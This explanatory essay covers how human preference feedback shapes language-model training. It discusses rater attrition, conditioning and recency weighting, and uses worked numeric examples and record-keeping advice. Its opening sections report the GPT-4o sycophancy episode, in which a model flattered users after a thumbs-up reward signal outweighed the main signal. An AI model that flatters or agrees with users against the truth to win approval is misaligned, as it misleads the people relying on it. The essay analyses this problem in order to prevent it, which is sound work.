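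OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to responses. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose an honest answer scores 2.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 1.5 on both. If the developer adds the thumbs signal at a weight of 0.3, the honest answer wins, 2.15 to 1.95. At a weight of 0.7, the flattering one wins, 2.55 to 2.35, even though no user has changed their mind and the honest answer still scores higher on the main signal.

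Nie and colleagues found biases in Meta's data that make this account more believable. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where compliments and thanks are common, and skipped it when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question earlier. The team chose not to use such signals directly as rewards. But the thumbs signal may not have been the only cause of the problem at OpenAI. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, an OpenAI model designer said the update had launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects.

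OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* says that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off before the launch, but standard evaluations generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the positive results from users persuaded the company to go ahead.

We can't be sure that OpenAI should have trusted its expert testers over its users. The company hadn't asked the testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. We also don't know how often testers had expressed similar doubts about updates that turned out well. A developer that recorded testers' impressions before every launch and compared them with what happened afterwards would have a much better idea of how much weight to give them.

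The usual consistency checks might not have caught the problem, because users who enjoy flattery can rate consistently, agree with each other and be easy for a reward model to predict. A more direct test would use prompts in which the user is plainly wrong and count how often the model's response points out the error. OpenAI acknowledged that its launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy.

In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A longer trial could have helped, but only if OpenAI had asked people the right questions, because people in the month-long experiment by Kirk's team came to enjoy the warm chatbots less while growing more attached to them.

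### How changes in the pool reach the model

When the same pool of raters labels outputs across several training updates, attrition affects the training data even if the developer keeps every label. Raters who stay longer contribute more labels, so their preferences have more weight in the data.

Suppose that 500 raters prefer short answers, 500 prefer detailed ones, and none of them change their minds. Each rater makes 100 choices per update. After each update, 80% of the raters who prefer short answers return, but only 50% of those who prefer detailed ones do, perhaps because detailed answers take longer to read.

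| Update | Raters who prefer short answers | Raters who prefer detailed answers | Choices for short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 2 | 400 | 250 | 62% |
| 3 | 320 | 125 | 72% |
| All three | – | – | 58% |

A reward model trained on all the choices will predict that people prefer short answers 58% of the time, although the original pool was evenly split. Giving more weight to raters who were less likely to return can reduce this bias, under the same assumptions as the earlier weighting example.

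Conditioning affects the feedback data when the experience of rating changes raters' choices. Suppose 60% of raters initially prefer answers with a friendly opening sentence. After reading thousands of these openings, only 40% do, while most users still like them. The developer trains on the new choices and the model stops producing friendly openings. Raters then rarely see a pair in which only one answer has such an opening, so their choices provide little evidence to correct the mistake. To prevent this, the developer can keep including some of these pairs and show them to fresh raters. Asking experienced raters why their preferences have shifted can't replace this check because they may make up a reason, as Wu's experiment on choice blindness suggests.

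### Giving recent choices more weight

If preferences change over time, it makes sense to rely more on recent choices. The simplest method is to discard old batches. A more gradual one multiplies each choice's contribution to the training objective by a weight that shrinks with age:

weight = λ^age

Here age is the number of batches since the rater made the choice, and λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, a choice from the latest batch counts fully, a choice one batch older counts half, and a choice two batches older counts a quarter.

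Suppose raters choose answer A over answer B 70% of the time in the first three batches and 40% in the last two. With equal weights, a reward model learns an average of 58%. If each batch counts half as much as the one after it (λ = 0.5), the model learns 47%.

If the change is real and users now prefer A 40% of the time, recency weighting reduces the error from 18 percentage points to 7. But if the drop comes from conditioning and users still prefer A 70% of the time, recency weighting increases the error from 12 points to 23. The raters' choices are the same in both cases, so no value of λ can be right for both. Recency weighting can also amplify the effect of attrition. In the example of short and detailed answers, a developer who used only the latest batch would learn a 72% preference for short answers instead of 58%.

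Developers often favour recent data for a different reason: it contains the current model's outputs. *Llama 2* recommends collecting new preferences before each round of training because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on outputs unlike those it has seen. For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on all the available preference data but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Even if a developer only wants to keep up with the model, using recent batches also gives more weight to the most recent raters and any habits they have developed.

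The developer can separate these two aims by having raters of different tenure rate recent outputs. If fresh raters also choose A about 40% of the time, and they come from the same population as the original raters, that is good evidence for giving recent choices more weight. If fresh raters choose A 70% of the time, the developer should give less weight to recent choices by experienced raters. For a product that people use every day, the developer also needs evidence from people who have used it for a while without rating it.

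When guidelines change, the developer knows when the change happened and which judgements it should affect. Suppose new guidelines require sources for medical claims. Old choices between medical answers may now be misleading, but old choices between poems are still useful, so relabelling the medical pairs would be better than discounting everything from before the change.

Discarding old data has other drawbacks. With λ = 0.5, five equal batches provide about as much information as 2.8 equally weighted ones, so random inconsistency has a larger effect. Old data can also preserve abilities that recent data doesn't cover. Meta trained one version of Llama 2 only on outputs from the previous version, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by including the best outputs from all earlier versions.

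Filtering by strength of preference can also favour some raters over others. For Llama 3, Meta discarded pairs of responses that annotators had judged to be similar. This removes many unreliable choices, but if experienced raters use "slightly better" more often than newcomers, the filter will discard more of the experienced raters' choices.

### What to record

A developer needs the right records to check these explanations, and many projects don't keep them. Harvey and colleagues cite a review of language datasets about negation, a third of which had no annotation guidelines.

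| Record | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Rater identity | Follow one person across updates and see how many choices each person contributed |
| Tenure | Compare new and experienced raters who judge the same outputs |
| Reason for leaving | Distinguish raters who quit from those the project removed or stopped inviting |
| Guideline version | Find the choices that a change in the rules may have made obsolete |
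| Model version | Tell whether the outputs changed at the same time as the ratings |

The developer should give each rater a permanent code, so that it can follow raters without storing their names alongside their choices. The code has to stay the same when a rater changes projects or returns after a break, or an experienced rater will look like a new one. The developer should also record each rater's tenure and any rating work for other companies.

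The developer should save the exact text of both responses, their order on the screen and the time of the choice along with the product name, because the name alone isn't enough to identify the model version. The log should also keep the choices of removed raters, marked with the rule that excluded each rater, so that someone can later test whether removing them changed the result.

In the example of short and detailed answers, a log with only dates and choices would show support for short answers rising from 50% to 72%, which looks like a change in taste. If the log also included rater codes, the developer could see that no one had switched. Recording the reasons for leaving might also reveal that raters who preferred detailed answers had left because the pay didn't cover the extra reading time.
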